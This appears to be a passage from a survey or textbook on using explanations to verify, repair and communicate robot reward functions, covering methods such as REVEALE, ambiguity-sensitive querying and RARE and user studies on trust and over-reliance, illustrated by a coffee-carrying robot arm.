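Mahmud and colleagues call their repair method REVEALE, short for reward verification and re-alignment using explanations. It starts from pairs of trajectories that somebody has ranked as better and worse. Their main example is the self-driving car that has only ever seen dogs with people. The drivers in its data always stop for people crossing with dogs, and at least four rewards fit this:

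| Reward | The car stops for | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | pedestrians | drives on | drives on |
| R2 | pedestrians with dogs | drives on | drives on |
| R3 (intended) | pedestrians or dogs | stops | drives on |
| R4 | any object | stops | stops |

More data from the same streets won't help if every dog there has a person with it. Suppose the car has learned R2. The repair then goes like this:

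1. A tester picks a situation from the existing data, such as a person crossing with a dog, and asks the car to explain its reward there.
2. The car gives the reward and an attribution score for each feature. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a follow-up from 2024, give example scores of 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects.
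3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. Here they reject it, because the dogs' own score is too low.
4. The program draws another reward that fits the data, say R3, and explains that one too. The tester says which explanation is closer to the right reasoning. (A tester who knows the right scores can supply them instead.)
5. The program updates its probabilities and explains whichever reward is now the most probable. The loop ends when the explanations pass in every test situation.

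The tester only has to notice that the car gives the wrong reasons for stopping in a situation they already know, without having to think of a dog crossing alone. Value alignment verification, by comparison, can show that a robot is misaligned but doesn't correct its reward.

The update in step 5 is Bayes' rule with an extra factor:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) P(D | R) P(R)

D is the set of ranked trajectories and C is the feedback on explanations. For linear rewards, P(C | R) is 0 if R conflicts with any of the feedback, and the same positive number for every other R. If the tester ranks one explanation above another, R conflicts with that ranking when R's explanation is more similar to the lower-ranked one.

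With the mug robot, the explanation can be the list of weights, because that is the gradient of a linear reward. The owner sees (−4, 0, −5, −1) for tilt, laptop, person and path length, and rejects it. The program offers an alternative with a laptop weight of −2, and the owner says that this is better. The owner could give both answers with no laptop on the table. Mahmud and colleagues compare explanations of linear rewards by cosine similarity, which depends on the proportions between the weights and not on their overall size. By that measure, if the other three weights are settled, the owner's preference for the alternative rules out every laptop weight above about −0.98. The robot switches to the long way round at −1, so this excludes nearly all the weights that would send the mug over the laptop.

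Later questions are harder to answer. If the program offers laptop weights of −2 and −4, their similarities to the owner's true weights are 0.991 and 0.993, so the owner should pick −4, but hardly anyone could tell. Picking −2 does little damage, because although it rules out the true weight of −3, it leaves −2.9.

Approving the wrong explanation is much worse. The program treats an approved explanation as exactly right, so if the owner glances at the original display and approves it, the program assigns probability 0 to every reward with different proportions, including the one the owner wants. The loop would end with the laptop weight still at 0. This mistake is plausible, because people who checked written specifications in one of the experiments on detection leaned towards approving them.

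Wrong answers do less harm when the reward is a neural network. The method then balances agreement with the feedback against fit to the ranked trajectories, so a single wrong answer pulls the reward in the wrong direction but doesn't exclude the right one. *REVEALE*, an earlier workshop version by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, also lets the tester decline to answer, which seems sensible for questions like −2 against −4.

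### How much each ranking rules out

Mahmud and colleagues calculate how many rankings the tester has to give. They measure reward ambiguity by the size of the set of rewards that still fit. To shrink it by x% in expectation, it is enough to have

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

ranked pairs of randomly generated gradient explanations. Each ranking draws a flat boundary through the space of possible weights and discards everything on one side. A random boundary discards half the space on average, so k rankings leave 1/2ᵏ of it. Three rankings remove 87.5% of the ambiguity and seven remove just over 99%.

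So little work is enough only under several assumptions. The intended reward must be linear in the features, the tester must make no mistakes, and the tester and the program must agree on what makes two explanations similar. The explanations must also be random, which Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice. The program draws its alternatives from rewards that already fit the data, and these may well resemble each other on most features. In the experiments, accuracy levelled off only at 64 rankings for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

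The size of the remaining set is also a rough guide to how the robot will behave. Rankings could rule out most of the candidates by settling the weights for tilt and people, but still leave the laptop's weight uncertain.

If the reward is linear and the tester can write out the correct gradient explanation, one explanation is enough to determine the reward, because it contains all the weights. A correct saliency map is less informative because it leaves out the weights' signs. With the mug's four features, up to 16 combinations of signs would fit the same map.

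### Five simulated domains

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE on five small problems. In each, the training data left something unclear that mattered in the test environments. The table gives the average true reward that agents earned in those environments, depending on what they had learned from:

| Domain | What the training data leave unclear | Ranked trajectories only | Plus ranked gradients | Plus ranked saliency maps | True reward known |
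|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | whether water is bad or just its usual location | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | how to treat dogs without people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | how to treat lava, which never appears | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | whether roads with good phone reception or few accidents are better | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | whether colour distinguishes coins from enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

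LavaLand is the domain closest to the mug robot's problem, since a robot that never sees a laptop during teaching has no reason to avoid one. Ranked gradients completely fixed the problem in LavaLand, although none of the test situations contained lava. Adding more ranked trajectories didn't fix it. Across the domains, the baseline's accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks.

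In DogWalk, the car did far worse with correct feedback on saliency maps than with no feedback on explanations. The program learned from the maps that dogs were important but not whether to stop for them, because the maps didn't show whether a feature's effect was positive or negative.

These experiments used simulated feedback and had no human participants. The 2024 follow-up describes explanation-based checks as simple and effective for non-expert users, but it repeats the 2023 results and adds no human data. The method assumes that the feedback is correct, and Mahmud and colleagues leave inaccurate testers to future work. That is a big gap, because testers have to judge attribution scores, and people who saw saliency maps of a Pac-Man agent were no better than chance at naming its goal.

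### Asking for another demonstration

*Robots That Know What to Ask* presents Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), in which the robot names a feature that varied widely across the owner's demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations. The wide variation suggests that the owner neglected the feature. The owner never sees the robot's weights or attribution scores.

Whether a spread is wide depends on the feature. A spread of 10 cm might be large for height above the table but small for distance to a person, so Merker and colleagues first simulate demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it. The robot then compares the spread it observed with both groups and picks the set of neglected features that best explains the whole pattern of spreads. A wide spread might also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, and the new demonstrations are meant to show whether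 they don't care or just overlooked it.

The robot now has two sets of demonstrations, which it shouldn't read in the same way. ASQ therefore gives each feature its own value of β, the number that stands for how rational the person is:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

If βᵢ is 0, the demonstration says nothing about feature i, and any weight fits it equally well. For the mug robot, the settings would be:

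| | β for the laptop | β for the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | low | high |
| New demonstrations | high | low |

Suppose the owner concentrates so hard on the laptop that they let the mug tilt by 1 unit, when they could have taken the same route with no tilt. The robot is considering two tilt weights, the correct one of −4 and a wrong one of 0. If β is 1 for tilt, the tilted demonstration has a probability of 0.018 under the correct weight and 0.5 under the wrong one, so it shifts the odds by a factor of about 28 towards the wrong weight, which puts no penalty on tilting the mug. If β is 0 for tilt, both probabilities are 0.5 and the odds don't change.

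In simulations with four features, one of which was neglected, ASQ did better than asking for demonstrations of randomly chosen features, whichever feature was neglected. The simulated teacher completely ignored every feature the robot hadn't asked about, which real people probably wouldn't do.

### What the sentence added

Merker and colleagues ran a study with 12 people and a real Franka arm. They compared naming the neglected feature with giving no guidance and with showing a rollout, in which the robot carried out the best route under its current learned reward. Participants knew all four goals from the start: keep the mug upright, low over the table, away from electronics and away from people. The study therefore tests whether naming a feature can direct people's attention to something they already know matters, but not whether it would help someone who had never thought about keeping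 the mug away from electronics.

For each person, the researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of original ones and learned a reward from both. They scored it by the true reward of the trajectories it selected, as a share of the range across all test trajectories. These are the average changes in that score:

| What people got before demonstrating | How the robot read the two sets | Change in score |
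|---|---|---|
| No guidance | alike | −0.018 |
| Rollout | alike | −0.016 |
| Named feature | alike | −0.017 |
| Named feature | with different β values | +0.021 |

In the main comparison, the last row differs significantly from each of the top two (p < 0.001 for both). In the third row, however, where the robot treated all the demonstrations alike, naming the feature did not help, and the learned reward got slightly worse, as it did in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the different β values to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (every p was at least 0.183), although the condition with the named feature still performed best.

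The experiment shows that the whole method works, but not that the robot's sentence improves the demonstrations. Much of the gain came from knowing which feature people had neglected and interpreting the data accordingly, which a robot could do without saying anything. Merker and colleagues reply that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot can't know what people were attending to. That is a fair point about the new demonstrations, but it is less convincing for the originals, since the robot has already worked out from their spread which feature people neglected. With 12 participants, the study could also have missed a real benefit of the sentence.

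Naming the feature did change people's behaviour. Most said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified the feature that needed attention. They also took less care with the other features. For example, when the robot asked about distance to the person, the distances that different participants kept from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without guidance. ASQ's weighting assumes this pattern, which is probably why the explanation did so badly without the weighting.

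The explanation hardly changed the average distance from the named object. In the laptop task, the distance score was 0.380 with the explanation and 0.378 without guidance. Merker and colleagues think the wording partly explains this. Some people took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" to mean they should show a safe working distance, and moved closer. Others kept as far away as they could. Adding the robot's current estimate might have helped, for instance "I don't avoid laptops at all. Should I?" The researchers themselves suggest pairing the name with a picture of the intended behaviour.

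Rollouts did no better than no guidance in the Franka study, but clips of the learned behaviour clearly helped people teach in the grid-world study by Gu and colleagues. Differences between the studies could explain this. In the grid world, people saw five clips after every round of teaching, and the usual problem was a part of the grid they hadn't covered, which is easy to spot when a route starting there fails. In the Franka study, people saw one route and had to work out which of four features was responsible for it.

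### Asking a question instead

Answering preference questions is less work than guiding an arm, and *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same diagnosis to choose the questions. The robot keeps what it learned about the features people attended to, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near 0. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so a standard method for picking informative questions selects questions about those features.

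In the user study, another 12 people compared routes on a screen. Each condition included ten questions about a task where the laptop was neglected and ten about a task where the person was neglected. Naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), made the questions easier to answer and, unlike in the Franka study, lowered workload (both p = 0.002). People showed no significant preference for these explanations in either study. As with ASQ, the robot also interprets answers differently when it gives an explanation. After naming a feature, it assumes that the answer depends on that feature alone. Merker and colleagues report no comparison that separates the explanation from this assumption, so the effect of the explanation alone is unclear here too.

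Concentrating on one feature can also make people neglect the others. An owner who thinks only about the laptop will prefer whichever route stays further from it, even if that route is very long or spills the coffee. From these answers, the robot can learn to avoid laptops but not how long a detour to accept. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped most after a few questions, and then the learned reward got worse with more answers. For the mug robot, this could leave the laptop weight at −1.5 instead of −3, which matters once the detour gets longer. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening people's attention again once the neglected feature is settled, but they haven't tested when to do so.

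### Finding the cause of a failure

The method in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a visible failure. The agents learned by imitating demonstrations, so the method repairs a policy and never produces a readable reward. It explains the failure with a counterfactual demonstration, a clip of the agent succeeding in an edited version of the scene where it failed.

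Suppose a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its user asks for a glass one. The user demonstrates how to fetch the glass mug. A program then edits the scene, changing as few things as possible, until the robot's policy nearly reproduces the user's actions. If making the mug ceramic is enough, the program shows the user a clip of the edited scene and prompts them to say whether the material should matter. If the user says no, the program makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of every material and trains the robot on them. It doesn't make the copies if the user says yes, as someone might who considers the glass object a cup, not a mug.

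Peng and colleagues tested this on 20 people, who gave 240 responses about two simulated agents that moved through grids and a simulated arm that placed objects on a table. People were much better at identifying the cause of a failure when they also saw the counterfactual than when they saw only the failed behaviour (p < 0.001 in all three settings). In a pilot for the arm task, none of five people could pick out the relevant features better than chance without a counterfactual. However, as the paper describes it, people answered once after seeing the failure and again after seeing the counterfactual, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

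The study also checked whether people would accept any edit the program suggested. In some tasks, the edited feature mattered, for example when the instruction was to go to the blue object and the agent succeeded only with a red one. People correctly rejected these edits 79% of the time. This is encouraging, though the researchers had told them what the agent was supposed to do.

They then fine-tuned the policies on extra copies of the demonstrations with a feature varied, choosing the right feature as often as participants had identified it. Policies improved faster when this rate matched participants' accuracy with counterfactuals than when it matched their accuracy without them. However, the demonstrations used to generate the counterfactuals came from a perfect demonstrator, not the participants. A clumsy demonstration might have matched the wrong edit, or none.

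This method might suit the mug robot well if the program could swap one object for another. After the robot carries coffee over the laptop, the owner demonstrates the longer path around it. The program finds that the robot would have taken that path by itself if the laptop had been a person. The owner sees the clip and can say that the robot should treat laptops and people the same way for this purpose. But this process can only start after the robot has carried coffee over the laptop.

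### When the explanation names the wrong feature

In both of Merker and colleagues' user studies, the robot always named the right feature. Outside an experiment, it will sometimes name the wrong one, and the weighting that made ASQ work could then make the learned reward worse.

Suppose the robot flags tilt when the neglected feature is really the laptop. It then discounts the correct evidence about tilt in the original demonstrations and continues to rely on their misleading evidence about the laptop. The owner concentrates on tilt and perhaps pays even less attention to the laptop. If they let the mug pass over the laptop, the robot is supposed to disregard that, but it also disregards any care they take to keep the mug away from it.

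The simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions* show part of this drawback. When the robot wrongly flags a feature that people had attended to, it resets a good estimate to 0. Its choices are worse until the answers to its questions replace the lost information. Merker and colleagues note that errors in the diagnosis carry over into everything that follows, and leave updating the diagnosis during the questions to future work.

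Asking people first whether the feature matters would catch some mistakes. Merker and colleagues propose this as an extension of ASQ, and the 79% that Peng and colleagues found suggests that people can often answer such questions. If the robot asked about the fork, an owner would surely say no. But tilt does matter, so the owner would say yes and go on demonstrating the wrong thing. To avoid this, they would have to know that the robot already understands tilt, which is what they were relying on the robot to tell them.

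The evidence on how wrong explanations affect people comes from other kinds of tasks. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each graph had a highlight that was supposed to mark the part that determined its class. The highlight overlapped with the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the AI's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. People's ratings of the explanations matched their prediction accuracy only in the group whose highlights were fully correct.

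Small errors in an explanation may therefore be tolerable, but naming the wrong feature out of four isn't a small error. Experiments with completely wrong explanations are closer to that case. In an experiment by Morrison and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues review, incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another, by Spitzer and colleagues, people who had received incorrect explanations about architectural styles also did worse when they later worked without the AI.

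A wrong explanation can also make people doubt a robot that is behaving well. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) ran a simulated driving study with 232 people in which some of the car's explanations contained errors. People rated the car's driving lower when the explanations had errors, even though the driving was identical. An owner who reacted the same way might correct reward weights that were already right.

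None of these people were teaching a robot. Adding a fourth condition to the Franka study, in which the robot names tilt when the laptop is the problem, would show whether people notice the mistake and how much their demonstrations harm the learned reward if they don't.

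## Explanations during live teamwork: performance and trust

In most of the repair methods described so far, the robot waits while a person judges its reasons or gives another demonstration. A working team can rarely pause like this. The mug robot's owner may be on a call, with the arm already moving, when the robot has something to tell them about its reward. Studies of live teamwork test whether explanations still help in these conditions, and whether they improve the team's results or only how people feel about the robot.

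### Three scouts and a commander

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, built a browser game in which a person commands three simulated robot scouts. The scouts have to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 × 20 tiles. On the way, they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles and collect gold. Only the commander sees how much each of these four goals counts, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts start by giving every goal 25%.

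In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. The commander can't steer the scouts or tell them the percentages. After a rejection, the scout makes a new plan with updated weights and carries it out without asking again, so the commander can't keep rejecting routes until the right one comes up. The scouts always propose the route that looks best under their current weights, because Yuan and colleagues wanted the proposals to show the commander what the scouts currently believed. The scouts might learn more from proposing routes they were less sure about.

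To learn the weights, the scouts assume that people tend to accept routes that serve their priorities. For one proposal,

P(accept | θ) = exp(β₁ θ·f₊) / [exp(β₁ θ·f₊) + exp(β₁ θ·f₋)]

where θ is the list of weights, f₊ adds up the expected progress on each goal over the plans that include the route, and f₋ does the same for the plans that leave it out. The scouts then shift θ in the direction that makes the commander's answers more probable, keeping the weights positive and their total at 1.

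Suppose a scout proposes a detour to collect gold (the numbers here are invented). The detour would lower the team's progress on time from 0.8 to 0.2 and raise its progress on gold from 0.2 to 0.8, with nothing else changed. The scouts start with a weight of 0.25 on each of these goals, which makes the two options equally good, so they expect the commander to accept with a probability of 0.5. The commander rejects the detour. With β₁ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the weight on time rises to 0.40 and the weight on gold falls to 0.10.

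The scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. They work out how each possible answer would have changed their weights, and assume the commander tends to pick the one that brings those weights closest to the true ones. Here the only other answer was to accept, which would have moved the weights the opposite way, so the scouts shift their weights further towards time. Fisac and colleagues' kitchen robot reasoned similarly about soup and salad, but only with a simulated cook.

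A separate model chooses the explanations, which are sentence templates filled in with the scouts' current weights and plans. After every round, the commander rates how satisfying the latest messages were. A hidden Markov model, which estimates something unseen from a sequence of observations, uses these ratings to track which kinds of explanation the commander finds useful. The scouts also shorten messages when they repeat them.

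Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students to three groups. One group saw only the proposals. A second also got a brief reason for each, for example that the route was in the top 1% for saving time. The third got the brief reason plus a fuller account of what the scout would gain and give up, and of how the scouts' weights were changing. Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, the researchers dropped 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as statistical outliers, leaving 45 in each group. Seven of the outliers were in the full-explanation group and two in the brief one, so removing them may have affected the comparison a little.

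| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' weights and the true ones | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did people's picture of the scouts' weights improve during the game? | no (p = 0.776) | yes (p = 0.002) | yes (p = 0.007) |

The first row gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and around 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, 0.2 means the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%.

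All three groups played with the same learning algorithm, so the explanations account for the difference between 0.2 and the two higher figures. The 0.2 itself came from the value learning, since the scouts' weights improved significantly during the game even without explanations (p = 0.007).

It's less clear that the explanations worked by improving people's understanding of the scouts' reward. In the second half of the game, people with full explanations estimated the scouts' weights more accurately than people with brief ones, but the two groups taught the scouts about equally well. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have had no attention left to use the extra detail, or that it couldn't help much with only eight possible combinations of answers per round. A simpler reading is that the brief sentence told people what a route was good for. Someone who knows that time matters most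 can accept a route after hearing that it saves time, without any idea of what the scouts believe.

A brief explanation of this kind would be risky for the mug's owner because it covers only benefits. The robot would say that route A, over the laptop, is short. The full explanation might add that the route passes close to the laptop, which would expose the error, but only if the robot had a laptop feature and reported drawbacks it gives no weight to.

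The commanders also had an advantage over the owner because their screens showed the correct percentages. Yuan and colleagues leave the effect of better alignment on task performance to future work. They measured trust and found no significant difference between the groups. They think this may be because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake.

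### Coaching the human

*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) presents Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), a method for cases where the robot has the right reward function and its human teammate doesn't. RARE assumes that a teammate who chooses poor actions is planning sensibly but is missing part of the reward function.

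In one illustration of RARE, one corner of a grid is worth 10 points and another is worth 100. If a person walks towards the 10, the robot infers that they probably don't know about the 100. RARE does this by listing every combination of reward components the person might know about, training a policy for each, and calculating how well each policy explains the person's actions. A planner then decides whether to interrupt by comparing the penalty for speaking with the penalty for letting the mistake happen.

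If the robot does speak, it first simulates what the person will do given their current understanding of the reward. It then adds the missing components one at a time, repeats the simulation, and picks the component that would improve the outcome most. In one sentence, the robot tells the person which failure they are heading for and which part of the reward explains it. The computation required grows quickly with the number of components, because a reward with 10 components has 1,024 combinations.

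Tabrez and colleagues tried this with 26 people and a real Sawyer robot arm. Each person filled half of a 6 × 6 board with coloured blocks while the robot filled the other half. No row could repeat a colour, and no two blocks of the same colour could touch. The robot knew every solution to the board. When someone picked a block that would make the puzzle impossible, the robot interrupted before they could place it. It told one group only that the move would lead to failure, and told the other group which rule the move would eventually break.

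People found the robot significantly more helpful when it gave a reason with its warning than when it gave the warning alone (p < 0.009). People who heard reasons also rated the robot as more intelligent than did people who made no mistakes and so heard no warnings, but their ratings were not significantly higher than those of people who heard warnings without reasons. Ratings of the robot's sociability did not differ significantly.

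In a comparison the researchers hadn't planned, eight of the ten people who heard only the warning placed a block that ended the game, compared with two of the ten who also heard the reason. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p = 0.023. People in the first group wrote that they hadn't believed the robot, one because "it did not give details".

This is good evidence that people are more likely to heed a correct warning when it comes with a reason. It is weaker evidence that explanations correct someone's understanding of the reward. The participants had learned both rules and practised them on test puzzles before the game started, so they probably lacked foresight. One reported having "learnt to think of moves ahead" after the robot's help.

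RARE also depends on the robot's reward being right. Suppose the faulty mug robot coached its owner, who carries a cup along route B, the long way round. The robot looks for a gap in the owner's knowledge. By the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, someone who shared the robot's whole reward would choose B with probability 0.12, while someone who didn't know that path length matters would choose it with probability 0.5. The robot would therefore conclude, at odds of about 4 to 1, that its owner didn't know that path length matters, and it would recommend going over the laptop. Tabrez and colleagues note that their version looks only for components that the person is missing. It ignores the possibility that the person cares about something absent from the robot's reward, as the owner does here.

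### Speech, screens, touch and timing

One of the two people who ended the game despite hearing a reason had been too absorbed to listen, and "just heard some sound from the robot". Speech lets a robot explain itself to someone whose hands are full, but the listener can't go back to the words afterward. Habibian and colleagues (2025) surveyed how robots communicate what they have learned, covering visual and haptic (touch-based) interfaces as well as auditory ones. They conclude that people can teach better and trust the robot more when researchers develop its learning and communication together.

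The mug robot could show all four weights on a screen, but its owner would have to look away from the mug to read them. A buzz from a wristband as the mug nears the laptop would be hard to miss, but it wouldn't indicate whether the robot plans to avoid the laptop or ignore it. The arm can also communicate through its motion, as the Franka arm did in its rollouts, without extra equipment.

Explanations can also come after the work is over. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people used a driving simulator to help ground vehicles that sometimes needed a human to take over. After the first trial, an experimenter reviewed it with them in one of three ways. The review could highlight the road, the obstacles and the vehicle's autonomy in colour, alongside a record of the person's own steering. The researchers tested people's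 situation awareness with SAGAT questions. For a mug robot, such a review would let the owner study the reward while the arm is still, but it could prevent accidents only in later tasks.

### Adapting without explaining

A robot could also learn to match its user's reward function more closely without explaining its own. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested this with 24 students in a simulated search mission. The "robot" was a software adviser that recommended, at each of 40 sites, whether to send in an armoured vehicle before the soldier. The vehicle protected the soldier from any threat inside but took about 15 seconds to deploy. There were threats at 23 of the sites, and the soldier lost 5 points of health for each one encountered without protection.

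The adviser's reward had two weights, one for losing health and one for losing time, which added up to 1. It learned the user's weights from the recommendations they followed or overrode, and it allowed for the possibility that people follow advice because they trust it:

P(follow) = t + (1 − t)p

The user overrides the advice with probability (1 − t)(1 − p), where t is their trust, from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that they would have chosen the recommended action anyway.

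Suppose the adviser recommends the vehicle to someone who may care mostly about safety (p = 0.9) or mostly about speed (p = 0.2). If the person follows the advice, the odds shift towards safety by a factor of about 1.6 when trust is 0.5, but only 1.08 when trust is 0.9, because a trusting person would probably follow the advice whichever they cared about. The adviser learns far more if the person overrides the advice, which shifts the odds towards speed by a factor of 8 at any level of trust.

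Each student completed one mission with each of three advisers, without being told which was which. One did not learn the student's weights. Another learned them and used them to predict the student's behaviour, but recommended actions according to its own weights. The third learned the student's weights and recommended actions according to them.

| Average result | No learning | Learned but kept its own weights | Adopted the user's weights |
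|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission, 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Trust and agreement were significantly higher with the third adviser than with either of the others. Students also felt they performed better with it. Actual team performance, which combined remaining health and time according to each student's priorities, did not differ significantly.

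Bhat and colleagues think performance barely changed because the students had enough information to decide for themselves. The screen showed the estimated threat and the average search times, and students overrode bad advice. The third adviser mostly learned to recommend what the students would have done anyway.

None of the three advisers explained its reward, so alignment alone produced the gain in trust. Yuan and colleagues instead kept the learning algorithm fixed and varied the explanations, and trust didn't change. The tasks were very different, though, and the scouts' commanders had little to fear, so the two results don't establish that trust depends on a robot's behavior and not on its explanations. An experiment that varied both alignment and explanation in the same mission would be a better test.

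In the group's *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), personalised alignment raised trust only when the robot started without a good guess about people's values. When the robot had a good initial guess, alignment seemed to improve neither trust nor team performance.

Bhat and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a robot can have the wrong reward for a long time before its users lose trust in it. When threats were rare, simulated users kept trusting advisers whose weights were very different from their own, because they judged each recommendation by what happened at that site, and reckless advice usually turned out fine. An owner who judges the mug robot by spills might likewise trust it for months.

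### When explanations can improve the result

Explanations should help more when the situation is uncertain, because they add little when people can already decide well without them. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* supports this with a task in which people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI assistant. Performance dropped significantly when the correct diagnosis was uncertain, and the more advanced explanations improved it most in those cases. The assistant had no reward function to explain, so the result offers only a general lesson for robots about when to explain.

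The type of explanation also matters. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large comparison of explanation types in human-agent teaming, found benefits for counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. This makes sense for the mug, because the owner can't tell from "I'm 95% sure this is the best route" what the robot means by "best", but can learn almost everything they need from "I would go round if that laptop were a person".

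Researchers have to measure performance directly, because the adviser study shows that trust, workload and perceived performance can all improve even when actual performance does not. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation types in a dynamic simulator on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference.

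### Trusting a robot whose reward is wrong

The people who dismissed Sawyer's warnings when it gave no reasons were under-relying on it, meaning that they ignored a machine that was right. Giving reasons largely fixed this. But reasons might be just as persuasive when the robot is mistaken, which could lead to over-reliance, where people follow a machine that is wrong. One participant wrote that the robot had explained why a move was wrong "even though it was the right move", and added that the reasons made it easy to trust. The robot was correct, but this participant apparently trusted it while believing it was wrong.

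More recent studies had similar results. Participants in Solomon and colleagues' study accepted most of the harmful updates when they watched the new agent on a familiar board, and people in the Pac-Man study were often confident about the wrong goal.

A numerical example shows why over-reliance can be hard to spot in a team's results. Take the same mix of mug robots as before, a fifth of them faulty, and the same values for the owner (−6 for a good robot's delivery, −10 for a faulty one's, −7 for carrying the mug themselves). Suppose the robot gives the reason "this route keeps clear of people". That is true of both the good robot's route and the faulty one's, so it makes owners more willing to let either robot carry the mug. A display of the weights, by contrast, makes most owners stop the faulty one. The percentages are invented:

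| What the owner gets | Lets a good robot carry the mug | Lets a faulty robot carry it | Overall acceptance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% | −6.88 |
| "This route keeps clear of people" | 90% | 90% | 90% | −6.82 |
| The weights | 90% | 30% | 78% | −6.46 |

The reassuring reason raises acceptance the most. It also improves the average score slightly, because most robots are good and owners had been too wary of them. But owners also let 50% more faulty robots carry coffee over a laptop. If more than a quarter of the robots were faulty, the reassuring reason would make the average score worse. A study that reported only average trust would rank the reassuring reason above the weights.

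To catch this, researchers need to vary both the machine's accuracy and whether it gives explanations. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, thirty people worked with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy, once with explanations and once without. An equivalent study of reward explanations would give some people a robot with a faulty weight and check separately how often they stopped it. It would also need to test what people had understood. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* instead had people rate how explainable, understandable and predictable a rescue robot was, but an owner could give the faulty mug robot the highest rating on all three.

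A robot that says when it's unsure might earn more appropriate trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes experiments in which people sorted images with two equally accurate classifiers, one of which had learned to assess its own competence. The researchers predicted that self-assessment would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because the machine could ask for help when it needed it. The mug robot could similarly say that it was unsure about laptops. But this works only for errors that the robot suspects. If the owner's demonstrations had led it to settle firmly on a laptop weight of 0, it would carry the mug over the keyboard without warning anyone.

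Over-reliance also makes a robot slower to correct its reward function. A robot that learns from acceptances and rejections gets most of its information when people disagree with it, and a trusting owner seldom does. Bhat and colleagues' adviser allows for this by treating agreement from a trusting user as weak evidence. Yuan and colleagues' scouts use a formula with no term for trust, so a commander who accepted a route out of politeness or faith in the scouts would strengthen whatever weights had produced it. If the mug robot learned that way, a reassuring explanation could lead its owner to approve route A, and the robot would count the approval as evidence that laptops don't matter.
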